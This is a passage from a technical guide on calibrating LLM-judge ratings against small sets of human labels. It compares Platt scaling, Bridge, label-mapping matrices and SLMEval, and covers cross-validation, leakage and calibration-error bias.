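| Bridge, ordinal | 5 (four cutoffs and a slope) |
| Bridge, multinomial | 8 |
| Multinomial regression on raw probabilities | 20 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 24 |

With 40 labels, the ordinal model has eight labels per parameter, while multinomial regression on raw probabilities has two. The ordinal model saves parameters by assuming that whatever makes a 5 more likely also makes a 1 less likely, which is nearly always reasonable for a quality scale. Maia Polo and colleagues found that their two versions performed about equally well, and they prefer the ordinal one because it is simpler and easier to interpret. A larger model is most justified when the ratings have no natural order or when there are several hundred labels.

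### A table from judge labels to human labels

If the API returns only a bare rating, there is no distribution to adjust. van den Burg and colleagues learn a matrix that maps each judge label to a human label. They encode every judgment as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the column for the chosen label. Stacking the rows gives a matrix J for the judge and a matrix H for people. They then look for the W that minimises

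‖JW − H‖² + λ‖W‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This is ridge regression, and its solution is W = (JᵀJ + λI)⁻¹JᵀH. For a new item, the method looks up the row for the judge's label and returns the human label with the largest entry.

The formula is simpler than it looks. Each row of J contains a single 1, so JᵀJ just counts how often the judge used each label. If the judge gave label j to nⱼ labelled items, and people gave label k to nⱼₖ of those, then

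Wⱼₖ = nⱼₖ / (nⱼ + λ)

With the λ of 0.000001 that van den Burg and colleagues use, this is the share of responses with judge label j that people rated k. The method therefore replaces each judge label with the human label that most often went with it. If the judge gave a 4 to twelve labelled responses, and people rated seven of them 3, three of them 4 and two of them 2, every future 4 becomes a 3.

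This works even if the two scales differ, for instance when the judge gives one to five stars and people choose among "bad", "average" and "good". It can also correct for differences in how people and the judge use the same labels. In a task on medical questions, a nurse often chose "not medical" where the models chose "non-serious", and the matrix learned to map one label to the other.

This method has several weaknesses when there are few labels. The penalty λ does not protect against overfitting, because it shrinks all the entries in a row by the same factor and so never changes which one is largest. If a judge label doesn't occur in the fitting set, its row is all zeros and the result depends on how the software breaks ties. The mapping can also reverse the order of scores, for example by changing a judge's 2 to a 4 while leaving its 3 as a 3. Returning only the most common label discards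 the probabilities in the row, which an analyst could use as predictions.

The analyst can mix sparse rows with the overall distribution of human ratings. If πₖ is the share of rating k among all human labels, the probability of human rating k given judge label j can be estimated as (nⱼₖ + mπₖ)/(nⱼ + m), where m is a number of imaginary labels, such as 5. A judge label that never occurred then gets the overall distribution, while one that occurred fifty times gets a distribution close to that of its own counts.

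### SLMEval: one weight for each evaluated model

*SLMEval* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) uses human labels to correct a ranking of language models instead of the ratings of single responses. Its judge, a compressed version of Llama 3.1, compares responses from models i and j and gives each response a score from 1 to 10. Each evaluated model receives a positive weight p, and model i wins if pᵢ times its score is greater than pⱼ times model j's score.

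The weights add up to 1, and if people prefer model i to model j with frequency P, the weight pᵢ must be at least P(pᵢ + pⱼ). Many sets of weights satisfy these conditions, so Daynauth and colleagues choose the most even one, meaning the one with the highest entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. If people prefer i to j 60% of the time, for example, i's weight must be at least 1.5 times j's. If the judge scores i's response 6 and j's response 8, i wins after weighting, because 1.5 × 6 = 9 is greater than 8.

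The SLMEval study collected 360 human comparisons for each of two tasks in a to-do list application: writing a daily pep talk and recommending how to organise tasks. SLMEval's Spearman rank correlation with human judgments was 0.48 for pep talks and 0.57 for recommendations, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 for the best competing method on each task. On a public dataset, SLMEval predicted 58.8% of human preferences correctly, while a method based on GPT-4 reached 62.5% at about 30 times the cost.

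The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. The paper doesn't describe a held-out set for the two tasks, so the comparisons that determined the weights may also have produced the human ranking used to test them. In that case, the weights could score well even if the judge contributed nothing. The weights also rest on little data, with only six or seven comparisons for each of the 55 pairs formed by ten small models and GPT-4. If people's majority preferences are circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of weights satisfies the conditions.

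SLMEval also can't adjust items individually the way the other corrections can. All of a model's responses share one weight, so a good and a bad response from the same model get the same adjustment.

### Rankings stay the same, but accuracy can change

A strictly increasing correction turns a higher judge score into a higher corrected probability, so it keeps the order of the items and creates no new ties. Any measure that depends only on that order therefore stays the same. Afrin and Shihab state this for AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good item scores above a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half.

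This applies to temperature scaling, to Platt scaling with a positive slope, and to beta calibration with positive a and b. With few labels, the fitted slope in Platt scaling can be negative by chance, which would reverse the ranking. Afrin and Shihab therefore require it to be at least zero. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two items, but it can give them the same score.

Such a correction therefore doesn't help to pick the best of several responses, because the response with the highest raw score also has the highest corrected score. The order can change only if the analyst fits different corrections for different items, such as one curve for coding questions and another for essays, and then ranks all the responses together.

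A strictly increasing correction can still change accuracy by moving scores across 0.5. The Platt curve fitted earlier, with a = 1.10 and b = −1.04, maps a raw score of 0.72 to 0.5, so the corrected judge predicts that A will win only when the raw score is above 0.72. Predictions change only for pairs with raw scores between 0.50 and 0.72, and accuracy improves if A loses more than half of them. Temperature scaling maps 0.5 to itself, so it never changes accuracy.

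With three or more ratings, correction can change the most probable one even more. For the second response in the Bridge example, it went from the highest of the three ratings to the lowest. After correction, the middle rating is never the most probable for any response in that example, because the two human cutoffs are only 1.2 apart, less than the required 2 ln 2 (about 1.39). In a pairwise comparison, the middle rating is a tie, so a corrected judge's probabilities may add up to the right overall number of ties even though a tie is never its most probable rating for any single comparison.

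Temperature scaling on such a scale can change the order of the responses, although it keeps the ratings within each response in the same order of probability. Suppose one response has probabilities of 0.40 for the top rating and 0.60 for the next, and another has 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 for the top three. With β = 2, their probabilities of the top rating become 0.31 and 0.37, so the second response now ranks above the first.

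### When twenty labels give an infinite slope

With a small fitting set, maximum likelihood can fail to find a best slope for Platt scaling. Suppose people approved ten labelled items and rejected ten, and the judge gave all the approved items a logit of 2 (a probability of 0.88) and all the rejected ones a logit of −2. A larger slope always fits these labels better, so there is no best value. As the slope grows, the corrected probabilities approach 0 and 1, and the fitting program stops at a large slope that depends on its settings. Statisticians call this separation, because a single threshold separates the approved items from the rejected ones.

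The data don't justify such confidence. Ten approvals out of ten are compatible with a true approval rate as low as 0.74.

Temperature scaling has the same problem. Mattei and Loureiro prove that β has a unique best value if the judge's top label is wrong for at least one item in the fitting set, and that it otherwise grows without limit. A judge that agrees with people 90% of the time will agree with them on every item in about one in eight random samples of 20. The correction would then make the judge far more confident just because the sample was small.

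Rare ratings cause a related failure. A rating that people give 5% of the time is missing from 36% of random samples of 20 labels. Maximum likelihood then gives it a probability of zero, and the first new item with that rating makes the cross-entropy infinite. Multinomial regression can also easily separate a rating that occurs only once or twice from the others, because it has so many weights. Step 3 of Bridge uses plain maximum likelihood, so it needs the same protection on small fitting sets.

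One solution is to soften the labels. Platt scaling as originally proposed does not use targets of 1 and 0. With N₊ approved items and N₋ rejected ones, the targets are

(N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for approved items and 1/(N₋ + 2) for rejected ones

With ten positive and ten negative labels, the targets are 0.917 and 0.083. Lin, Lin and Weng prove in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* that a finite solution always exists with these targets. Because every target lies strictly between 0 and 1, the loss grows without limit as any item's prediction approaches 0 or 1.

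Another solution is to add a penalty for parameters that are far from a sensible starting point. For Platt scaling, the analyst can minimise

−Σ ln qᵢ(yᵢ) + (a − 1)²/(2τ²) + b²/(2τ²)

where qᵢ(yᵢ) is the corrected probability of the human label. This is equivalent to a Bayesian prior in which a is normally distributed around 1 and b around 0, each with standard deviation τ. With no labels, it leaves the raw judge unchanged, and as labels accumulate they outweigh the prior. For temperature scaling, Mattei and Loureiro suggest simply requiring β to be at most 1, so that the correction can never increase the judge's confidence.

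The table compares these methods on the twenty separated labels.

| Method | Slope | Corrected probability for the approved items |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | 1 | 0.88 |
| Maximum likelihood | infinite | 1 |
| Slope of at most 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Platt's softened targets | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| Normal prior with τ = 1 | 1.89 | 0.98 |

A prior with τ = 1 is quite weak here, and a smaller τ would keep the result closer to 0.88.

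The prior's centre matters as much as its width. Standard logistic regression software often pulls the slope toward 0 instead of 1, so with few labels the predictions move toward the overall approval rate and depend less on the judge's scores. That is a good default when those scores may be uninformative for the task. If the judge has agreed with people on similar tasks, a centre of 1 makes better use of the labels, because they are needed only to correct the judge's probabilities, not to test whether those probabilities are informative.

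## Splitting the labels and testing on held-out data

A correction usually looks better on the labels that produced it than on new ones. The twenty separated labels in the previous section are an extreme case, because Platt scaling with an infinite slope fits them perfectly but could fail badly on new data. To learn how a correction will perform on unrated items, the analyst has to test it on labels that played no part in making it:

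1. Decide what has to be new at test time, such as the prompt, the source document or the rater.
2. Split the labelled items by that unit, so that all the responses to one prompt, for example, go into the same set.
3. Fit each candidate correction on the fitting set.
4. Choose a candidate on the validation set, or by cross-validation within the labels outside the test set.
5. Score the chosen correction and the baselines on the test set once, and report the result.

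### What has to be new at test time

Responses to the same prompt share its topic and difficulty. BigGen Bench has four human-rated responses per prompt, so if an analyst put a random 80% of the responses in the fitting set, more than 99% of the test responses would share a prompt with at least one fitting response. A correction could then score well because it had learned about those particular prompts. Platt scaling can learn little about them because it uses only the judge's score, but a correction with covariates for topic or wording can learn much more.

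The problem grows with the number of responses per source. SummEval contains 1,600 machine-written summaries of 100 news articles, 16 per article. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) used word frequencies and other features to predict which summaries are easy for people to rate but hard for LLM judges. It describes five-fold cross-validation with the same share of positive cases in each fold. Unless each article's summaries were also kept in the same fold, the word frequencies could partly identify articles from the training data, and the classifier would do worse on new articles than in cross-validation.

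The right unit to hold out depends on how the analyst will use the correction. A team that runs the same prompts on every new model should hold out models rather than prompts, because it needs to know how well the correction works on a new model's responses. If one person's labels stand in for the views of many, the test labels should come from other people.

The labelled items should also be a random sample of the items that the correction will be applied to. TruLens' *From Judge Scores to Evidence*, a tutorial for an evaluation tool, split 72 SummEval summaries into three sets of 24 and kept all summaries of the same article in one set. Each set had eight summaries with low human scores, eight with medium scores and eight with high scores. This balance shows how well the judge does in each range, but a correction fitted to such a sample would learn the wrong rating frequencies.

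### Why the winning score is too good

An analyst might compare temperature scaling, Platt scaling and Bridge, each with a few smoothing constants. Each candidate's validation loss mᵢ is its true expected loss μᵢ plus some noise, and the candidate with the lowest loss tends to be one that was lucky. In symbols,

E[min mᵢ] ≤ min μᵢ

*Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* uses this argument to show that the winner's score tends to overestimate its accuracy, and warns that the effect can be significant with fewer than a few hundred samples. If ten candidates are all truly 70% accurate and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 81% on average on 40 validation labels. Corrections of the same judge make similar mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller than it is for different judges or prompts.

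Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this bias on simulated datasets. Each had 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 features of pure noise, so any classifier would be wrong half the time on new data. They tuned two types of classifier by cross-validation. The best settings had a cross-validation error rate below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets for one type and in 38% for the other.

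Their remedy is nested cross-validation. An outer loop sets aside part of the data, and an inner loop repeats the entire selection on the rest. The analyst scores the winner on the set-aside part only after the selection is finished. This gave an almost unbiased estimate of the error.

### Two ways to use 200 labels

Suppose an analyst has labels for two responses to each of 100 prompts and wants to choose among four corrections.

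With a single split, the analyst might use 60 prompts (120 labels) for fitting, 20 prompts (40 labels) for validation and 20 prompts (40 labels) for testing.

With nested cross-validation, the analyst divides the prompts into ten groups of ten. For each group, the analyst sets its 20 labels aside, chooses among the four corrections by five-fold cross-validation on the other 180, refits the best one on all 180, and predicts the 20 held-out labels. After ten rounds, every label has a prediction from a correction that never used it. The ten rounds take 210 fits, which a laptop can do in seconds, and require no new calls to the judge. Finally, the analyst runs the same selection on all 200 labels to get the correction to use.

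The table compares the two plans on the example from the first section, where people approve 70% of items, the raw judge gives each item a probability of 0.95, and the correction lowers this to 0.70. The calculations treat the labels as independent.

| | Single split | Nested cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for fitting and choosing | 160 | 180 in each round |
| Labels for testing | 40 | 200 |
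| Accuracy, with 95% interval | 70% ± 14 points | 70% ± 6 points |
| Reduction in cross-entropy, with 95% interval | 0.32 ± 0.30 nats | 0.32 ± 0.13 nats |

The single split can barely distinguish a large improvement from none. Cross-validation does much better because it tests on every label.

The result also depends somewhat on how the prompts are grouped. *Estimating misclassification error* advises repeating ordinary cross-validation 10 to 30 times with new groupings and averaging the results. This makes sense for nested cross-validation too. Twenty repeats produce 4,000 predictions, but there are still only 200 labels, so the intervals in the table don't shrink.

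Confidence intervals from cross-validation are slightly too narrow, because each label is used for both fitting and testing. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, give an example with 90 observations and 1,000 features in which intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. Bates and colleagues also prove that, for linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error over many possible fitting sets better than it estimates the error of the analyst's own model. Both problems are worst when there are many parameters relative to the number of labels. They should be minor for Platt scaling with 200 labels, and more serious for a multinomial regression with 20 parameters.

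Bates and colleagues also use the name "nested cross-validation" for their method of getting more accurate intervals. Unlike Varma and Simon's inner loop, it estimates uncertainty and doesn't choose a model.

A single split is better than cross-validation when a person makes the choices. An analyst who reads the judge's worst errors and rewrites its prompt can't start afresh in every fold, so the test labels have to be set aside before the reading starts. The TruLens tutorial studied errors on the first 24 summaries, rejected one new rubric on the second 24, froze another, and then ran the old and new versions on the last 24. The average error fell from 0.127 to 0.103 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the number of poor summaries that the judge passed rose from two to four out of eleven. With so few items, neither change is well established.

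With 200 labels, nested cross-validation is preferable if a program can make all the choices. Otherwise, the analyst could hold out 60 to 80 labels and choose the correction by cross-validation on the rest.

### How Bridge was tested

Maia Polo and colleagues had far more labels for testing Bridge. They used 2,780 rated responses to 695 BigGen Bench prompts and 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, minus a few exclusions. They put 80% of each dataset in a training pool and 20% in a test set. They split Chatbot Arena at random and BigGen Bench by prompt, so that all four responses to a prompt were in the same set. From the training pool they drew 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320 labels to fit each correction. They repeated the procedure with ten random seeds and reported the means and standard deviations of results averaged over all the judges.

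The BigGen Bench test set had about 550 responses, many more than most of the fitting sets. That size makes sense for research on what 20 labels can do, but a user with only 20 labels can't check the result this way. The 695 prompts belong to 77 tasks, about nine prompts per task, so most tasks probably appeared on both sides of the split. The results therefore apply to new prompts from familiar tasks.

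The protocol as described has no validation set. That matters little for comparing methods with fixed settings, but a user who tries several smoothing constants or prompts would need one.

The spread over seeds shows how much the result depends on which labels were in the fitting set. This matters because a user with 20 labels gets only one such draw. However, if results were averaged over judges before the spread was computed, the spread understates the risk for a user with one judge.

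The spread doesn't measure how much the result would change with a new sample of test prompts or different raters. Maia Polo and colleagues don't make clear whether they redrew the 80:20 split for each seed. If they kept it fixed, all ten results share the quirks of one test set. If they redrew it, the test sets still overlap and come from the same pool. Either way, dividing the standard deviation by √10 would not give a valid standard error for new data. More seeds would make the average steadier but add no human labels.

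### Weaknesses of each measure

Accuracy may not reflect most of a correction's effect, and it looks high whenever one rating is common. If people approve 90% of responses, a program that always answers "approve" is 90% accurate.

Cross-entropy can depend heavily on a single item when the test set is small. If the judge gives the human label a probability of 0.001, that item's loss is 6.9 nats, which adds 0.17 to the average over 40 test labels. At a probability of 0.000001, the lowest that Afrin and Shihab allowed, the item adds 0.35, more than the whole improvement in the table above. The comparison can therefore depend on where the analyst clips the probabilities, so the same limit should apply to every method. The Brier score is a useful check because no item can add more than 1 to its sum in a yes-or-no task.

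Binned calibration error has a different problem, which is that it's usually too high in small samples. The gap in each bin is an absolute value, so chance differences in either direction count as error and never cancel out. For a perfectly calibrated predictor with probabilities close to p and b items in each bin, the expected error is roughly

√(2p(1 − p) / (πb))

For probabilities close to 0.5, that is about 0.16 with six items per bin and 0.05 with 55. Afrin and Shihab had six items per bin, with 24 test items in four equal bins, and they interpret the measure only in aggregate. Bridge's BigGen Bench tests had about 55 items per bin, with ten bins for each rating. Averaging over more bins or more ratings makes the figure less variable but doesn't remove the bias.

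Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) studied this bias in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by simulating classifiers with known calibration error. A perfectly calibrated classifier tested on 200 items in 15 equal-width bins regularly appeared to have a large error. The estimates were less biased when each bin held the same number of items, as in the Bridge tests. With fewer than 500 items, even the best method in their detection test could reliably detect only calibration errors above 10 percentage points, and it needed more than 10,000 items to detect an error of 2 points.

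The bias can also change which correction appears best. For ten image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues compared three recalibration methods and used a fitted statistical model to determine which was best. Ranking the methods by the usual binned error gave the same best method for three of the ten classifiers. Ranking them by another version of the error did so for seven. That version uses as many equal-sized bins as possible while the observed frequencies still rise from bin to bin.

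The bias can also distort comparisons between judges. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) derives the bias for a squared version of the measure and finds that, for classifiers that are right more than half the time, it shrinks as accuracy rises. A more accurate judge can therefore appear better calibrated just because its calibration estimate is less biased.

A simple check is to simulate the bias. The analyst draws artificial labels from the corrected probabilities, computes the calibration error, and repeats this a thousand times. The probabilities are perfectly calibrated for the artificial labels by construction, so an error on the human labels that falls within the range of the simulated errors is no evidence of miscalibration.

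In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) propose an estimate that errs in the other direction. They use cross-validation to fit a second correction to the probabilities under test, then measure how much it reduces the loss on held-out items. If the probabilities are already calibrated, there is no loss left for a correction to remove. An imperfect second correction achieves only part of the possible reduction, so the estimate is too low on average. Their method can measure the same absolute gaps as binned error, so together the two give a rough range. They also prove that no unbiased estimator exists, even in a very simple setting.

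### Baselines

As the first section showed, predicting the overall approval rate for every item is perfectly calibrated but can't tell responses apart. This is one reason Afrin and Shihab rely mainly on the Brier score and cross-entropy. It is also why a test should include baseline predictions that don't use the judge.

| Baseline | What it means if the correction does no better |
|---|---|
| Raw judge | The correction has not helped. |
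| Most common human label | The judge's predicted ratings are no more accurate than a constant guess. |
| Frequencies of the human labels | The judge's scores have not improved the probabilities. |
| Model fitted on covariates without the judge | The judge adds nothing to features such as length. |

The analyst should estimate the last three on the fitting set, just like the correction. With few labels, the frequencies need smoothing.

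In the example, the corrected judge's prediction of 0.70 is just the overall approval rate, which can be calculated from the human labels without running the judge. The reduction of 0.32 nats therefore doesn't show that the judge adds any information beyond those labels.

The raw judge's cross-entropy is also easy to beat if the judge is overconfident, since almost any method that softens its probabilities will lower the cross-entropy. Maia Polo and colleagues compared Bridge with the raw judge, with multinomial regression on the judge's probabilities and, in a smaller test, with adding labelled examples to the judge's prompt. All of these use the judge, so the comparison shows which correction is better, but not how much of the improvement comes from knowing how often people give each rating.

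### Intervals for a difference

When two methods predict the same items, the analyst should subtract their losses item by item and compute the interval from those differences. In the example, the raw judge and the correction both have high losses on the items that people reject, and subtracting removes part of this shared variation. With 40 test labels, the 95% interval for the improvement is 0.32 ± 0.30 nats. Treating the two losses as independent would give ± 0.44, too wide to distinguish the improvement from zero.

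When comparing the accuracy of two methods, only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong matter. Suppose a correction fixes seven mistakes and introduces three on 100 test items. Accuracy rises by four points, but if the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

Several responses to one prompt provide less information than the same number of responses to different prompts. If each prompt has m responses and their loss differences have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the responses were independent. With ρ = 0.3, the 550 or so test responses in BigGen Bench provide about as much information as 290 independent ones. So do SummEval's 1,600 summaries, because there are 16 for each article.

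The bootstrap can account for this without an estimate of ρ. The analyst draws prompts at random with replacement, includes all the responses to each one drawn, computes the average difference in loss, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. With only 20 test prompts, the interval is rough. When computed on a single test set, it also treats the fitted correction as fixed. It therefore includes uncertainty from the choice of test set, which a spread over seeds leaves out, but not uncertainty from the choice of fitting set.

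Some comparisons have more than one kind of cluster. Afrin and Shihab had 448 results from eight judges and eight subject areas, and many results shared a judge or a set of test items. They resampled both judges and subject areas 2,000 times. They also point out that there were only 64 combinations of judge and subject area, so there is less evidence than the 448 results suggest.

### The limit set by human disagreement

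Even the best possible correction can't match every human label if people disagree. Let pₖ be the probability that a randomly chosen rater gives an item rating k. The best prediction is the most popular rating, which matches one rater's label with probability max pₖ. Two random raters agree with probability Σ pₖ². For any item,

Σ pₖ² ≤ max pₖ ≤ √(Σ pₖ²)

If pairs of raters agree on a share A of items, the highest possible accuracy against a single rater lies between A and √A. With 70% agreement, the limit is between 70% and 84%, so a correction that scores 68% could have as little as 2 points of room to improve or as much as 16.

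This also means that a judge can agree with a rater more often than another rater does without rating better than people do, because the judge can always predict the most popular rating, while each person gives their own.

To estimate A, the analyst needs a second person to rate some of the test items. If that person rates 50 items, an estimate of 70% has a standard error of about 6 points. These second ratings use a quarter of a 200-label budget, but without them the analyst can't tell a poor correction from a task on which people disagree.

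The choice of raters can matter as much as the choice of judge. SummEval has ratings from three experts and five crowd workers. Cong and colleagues estimated the quality of each summary from the ratings of seven LLM judges and, separately, from the human ratings. The rank correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.41 with all eight human raters and 0.69 with only the experts.

### How test labels leak into the correction

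Labels can influence a correction before anyone fits it. If an analyst uses all 200 labels to choose the judge's prompt and then splits them to fit and test a correction, the test labels have already influenced the judge's scores. The test result will be too optimistic even if the correction is fitted properly. The same happens if a test item appears among the judge's in-context examples.

Choosing covariates has the same effect. Suppose an analyst measures 47 features of each response, the number that Maia Polo and colleagues started with, and none of them is related to human ratings. If the features are independent, the best of them will typically have a correlation of about 0.24 with 100 labels by chance. If the analyst uses all the labels to pick that feature, it will also appear to work on the test items.

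Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, compared the leak from feature selection with the leak from tuning. They generated 50 features of pure noise for samples of 20 to 1,000, selected a subset, tuned a classifier, and checked whether its estimated accuracy stayed near 50%. When they selected features on all the data, the estimate was too high at every sample size, even if they tuned the classifier properly. When they selected features inside each fold but tuned on all the data, the bias was much smaller. An analyst who can't put every step inside the cross-validation loop should therefore put feature selection there first.

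Some features carry information that won't be available later. Cong and colleagues left out the identity of the system that wrote each summary to avoid leaking labels. A correction that uses this feature can learn how good each system is on average, which helps on the same systems but not on a new one.

Using the judge's outputs on test items is not data leakage, as long as the human labels for those items stay hidden. Bridge can estimate latent scores for labelled and unlabelled items together, and in practice a user will also have the judge's outputs for the unlabelled items.

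A test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. An analyst who checks it, changes the prompt and checks it again has turned it into a validation set. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* found considerable optimistic bias from reporting only the best of 124 results. If the first test is disappointing, the analyst can improve the correction, but will then need new labels to test it.

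The judge's training data may already include the human labels from public datasets such as SummEval or Chatbot Arena. Splitting the labels afterward doesn't remove this leak, but collecting labels privately avoids it.

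## What small label sets achieve: fitted corrections against examples in the prompt

An analyst with a hundred human labels can fit a correction to the judge's scores or put some of the labelled items in the judge's prompt as examples. The correction works better in most published comparisons, though its advantage is smaller than the headline figures suggest, and a 2026 study found that the examples worked better. Which method does better depends largely on whether the test measures how close the judge's ratings are to human ratings or only how well the two correlate.

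### Bridge with 20 to 320 labels

Maia Polo and colleagues first tested Bridge using only the judge's probabilities, without covariates, because covariates are hard to use with a small fitting set. Averaged over six judges, both versions of Bridge improved on the raw judges in cross-entropy, calibration error and accuracy on both BigGen Bench and Chatbot Arena. They describe the gains as consistent, but plot them instead of listing the numbers.

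Multinomial regression on the judge's probabilities also beat the raw judges on every measure. Bridge never did worse than this baseline and did clearly better on BigGen Bench, which Maia Polo and colleagues attribute to the assumptions built into their model. The parameter counts support this explanation. On BigGen Bench's five levels, multinomial regression has 20 parameters and ordinal Bridge has five, so the regression has only one label per parameter in the smallest fitting set. On Chatbot Arena's three outcomes, the regression has six parameters and Bridge has three, so Bridge's assumptions remove fewer parameters. A stronger penalty on the regression's weights would probably also narrow the gap on BigGen Bench.

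This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement depends on the judge. That question matters more for the other large test of a fitted correction.

### An average gain of 142%

van den Burg and colleagues tested their table from judge labels to human labels on 29 rating tasks, including summaries, translations, medical questions and step-by-step reasoning. The judges were Claude-3 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama-3 70B. For each task they used 100 labels to fit the table and 300 to test it, or a quarter and three quarters of the smaller datasets, and averaged the results over ten random splits. They report that the correction raised agreement with people by 142% on average.

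That figure is an average of relative gains, so tasks on which the raw judge was almost always wrong dominate it. A rise from 5% to 80% accuracy counts as a gain of 1,500%, while a rise from 50% to 80% counts as 60%. Two of the 29 tasks resemble the first example. Claude-3 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 4.5% to 79.7% on judging the fluency of summaries and from 5.6% to 79.9% on classifying a chatbot's replies to medical questions. These two tasks account for 103 of the 116.5 percentage points in its average gain, 97 of 143 for Mixtral and 146 of 167 for Llama-3.

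The table gives other summaries, calculated from the accuracies that van den Burg and colleagues list for each task. Gains in the last four columns are in percentage points, and a task counts as worse if its accuracy fell at all.

| Judge | Average relative gain | Same, without the two tasks | Median gain, 100 labels | Tasks made worse | Median gain, 20 labels | Tasks made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
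| Claude-3 Sonnet | 117% | 14% | 4.9 | 4 of 29 | 1.8 | 8 of 29 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 143% | 49% | 14.4 | 4 of 29 | 9.9 | 5 of 29 |
| Llama-3 70B | 167% | 22% | 4.8 | 6 of 29 | 1.8 | 10 of 29 |

The two stronger judges typically gained about five points from 100 labels. With 20 labels, the gain was less than two points, and the correction reduced Llama-3's accuracy on a third of the tasks.

The method needs more labels than Bridge because it chooses a replacement for each judge rating separately. On a five-level scale, 20 labels leave about four for each judge rating. Suppose that when the judge gives a 4, people give a 3 in 50% of cases, a 4 in 30% and a 2 in 20%. The best replacement is a 3, but four labels will identify it only about 59% of the time, if ties are broken at random. With 20 labels for that one judge rating, the chance is more than 80%. Bridge avoids much of this problem because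 all the labels help estimate the same five parameters.

### When the corrected judge gives one answer to everything

On several of the 29 tasks, the three judges had almost the same accuracy after correction, however far apart they had started. When rating the risk level of medical questions, they went from 40%, 43% and 21% to 85.0%, 85.3% and 85.2%. The correction had probably replaced every judge rating with the most common human one. If about 85% of the human labels are the same, that label will usually be the most common one among the items with any given judge rating, so the corrected judge gives it to every item.

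Other results strongly support this explanation. On each of the four tasks about contradictions in step-by-step reasoning, Mixtral's corrected accuracy and its standard deviation over the ten splits were identical to two decimal places whether van den Burg and colleagues used the larger or the smaller fitting set. In a variation with examples in the prompt, Mixtral scored 55% on one of these tasks before correction and Llama-3 scored 84%. After correction, both scored 96.93%, with a standard deviation of 1.13. Two different models would be unlikely to match so exactly if their own ratings still affected the result.

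Always giving the most common rating maximises accuracy when the judge's ratings carry little information. But an analyst can do that without a judge, and van den Burg and colleagues do not report how accurate it would be. Any model would do equally well on tasks where the corrected rating is constant, which weakens one of their main conclusions, that the correction lets a small model perform as well as a much larger one.

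On other tasks, the correction did use the judge's ratings. For the medical replies, it learned to change "non-serious" to the nurse's label, "not medical". The corrected accuracies were 80%, 68% and 75% for the three judges, so the choice of judge still mattered. One or two labels per category were enough for most of the gain in accuracy. On a task about following instructions, where the raw judges were already 77% to 87% accurate, the correction changed no ratings.

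van den Burg and colleagues also point out that the corrected judges agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other on four of the six tasks with several annotators. As the previous section explained, a program that always predicts the most popular rating can do this. In any case, Claude-3 Sonnet had already passed that mark on four of the six before any correction.

### Examples in the prompt

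In the same study, adding one example for each possible rating to the prompt raised average accuracy by 0.8 points for Claude-3 Sonnet and 1.1 for Mixtral, but lowered it by 1.4 for Llama-3. The examples were items on which the human raters agreed. Accuracy on single tasks changed much more. Claude-3 Sonnet's accuracy on the fluency of summaries rose from 4.5% to 35.6%, while Mixtral's accuracy on their consistency fell from 69% to 12%.

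These averages are in percentage points, while the 142% is a relative gain, so they can't be compared directly. In percentage points, the correction's average gains were 10.4, 20.4 and 11.8. In relative terms, the examples improved Claude-3 Sonnet's accuracy by about 24% on average, nearly all of it from the fluency task. The correction is well ahead on either scale. It also used far more labels, with 100 for most tasks, while the prompt had one per rating, or seven for the translation task.

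With the correction applied, adding examples to the prompt raised Claude-3 Sonnet's average accuracy by only 0.3 points.

Maia Polo and colleagues made a fairer comparison by putting the same labelled items in the prompt that they used to fit Bridge. The examples improved the raw judge slightly, and Bridge improved it much more. This evidence is limited because they used only GPT-4o-mini and a single random split, and stopped at 80 examples to limit cost and prompt length. They also tested the examples and the correction only separately. Examples might change which responses the judge prefers but leave it just as overconfident, in which case cross-entropy would stay high until the new scores were recalibrated.

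Long prompts are expensive because the judge processes them again for every item. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) lists a price of $2.50 per million input tokens for GPT-5.4. At that price, 80 examples of 500 tokens each would add 10 cents per item, or $100 for a thousand items, before any discount for repeated text. Applying a fitted correction adds no cost per item.

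Newer judges don't necessarily make better use of examples. In *Jury Duty* (2026), Lee, Sharma and colleagues asked six models that can read images, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to rate 626 pictures of food, clothing and buildings from the United States and China. Five American and five Chinese annotators rated the same pictures from 1 to 5. The judges rarely gave a 1 or a 2, doing so only 10% to 24% of the time on the 213 pictures that the Americans rated 2 or lower on average.

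Lee and colleagues then put five rated pictures in the prompt, one for each rating from 1 to 5. The judges gave more high ratings, even though the examples included a 1 and a 2. The examples also moved the judges further from the American annotators. On a scale where −1 is the Chinese average and +1 the American one, judges told to answer as an American scored −0.20 on the Chinese pictures. Adding any of four sets of examples, including those that Americans had rated, lowered this to between −0.30 and −0.37. Many of the pictures were chosen because the two groups disagreed about them, so the size of this effect may not carry over to ordinary tasks.

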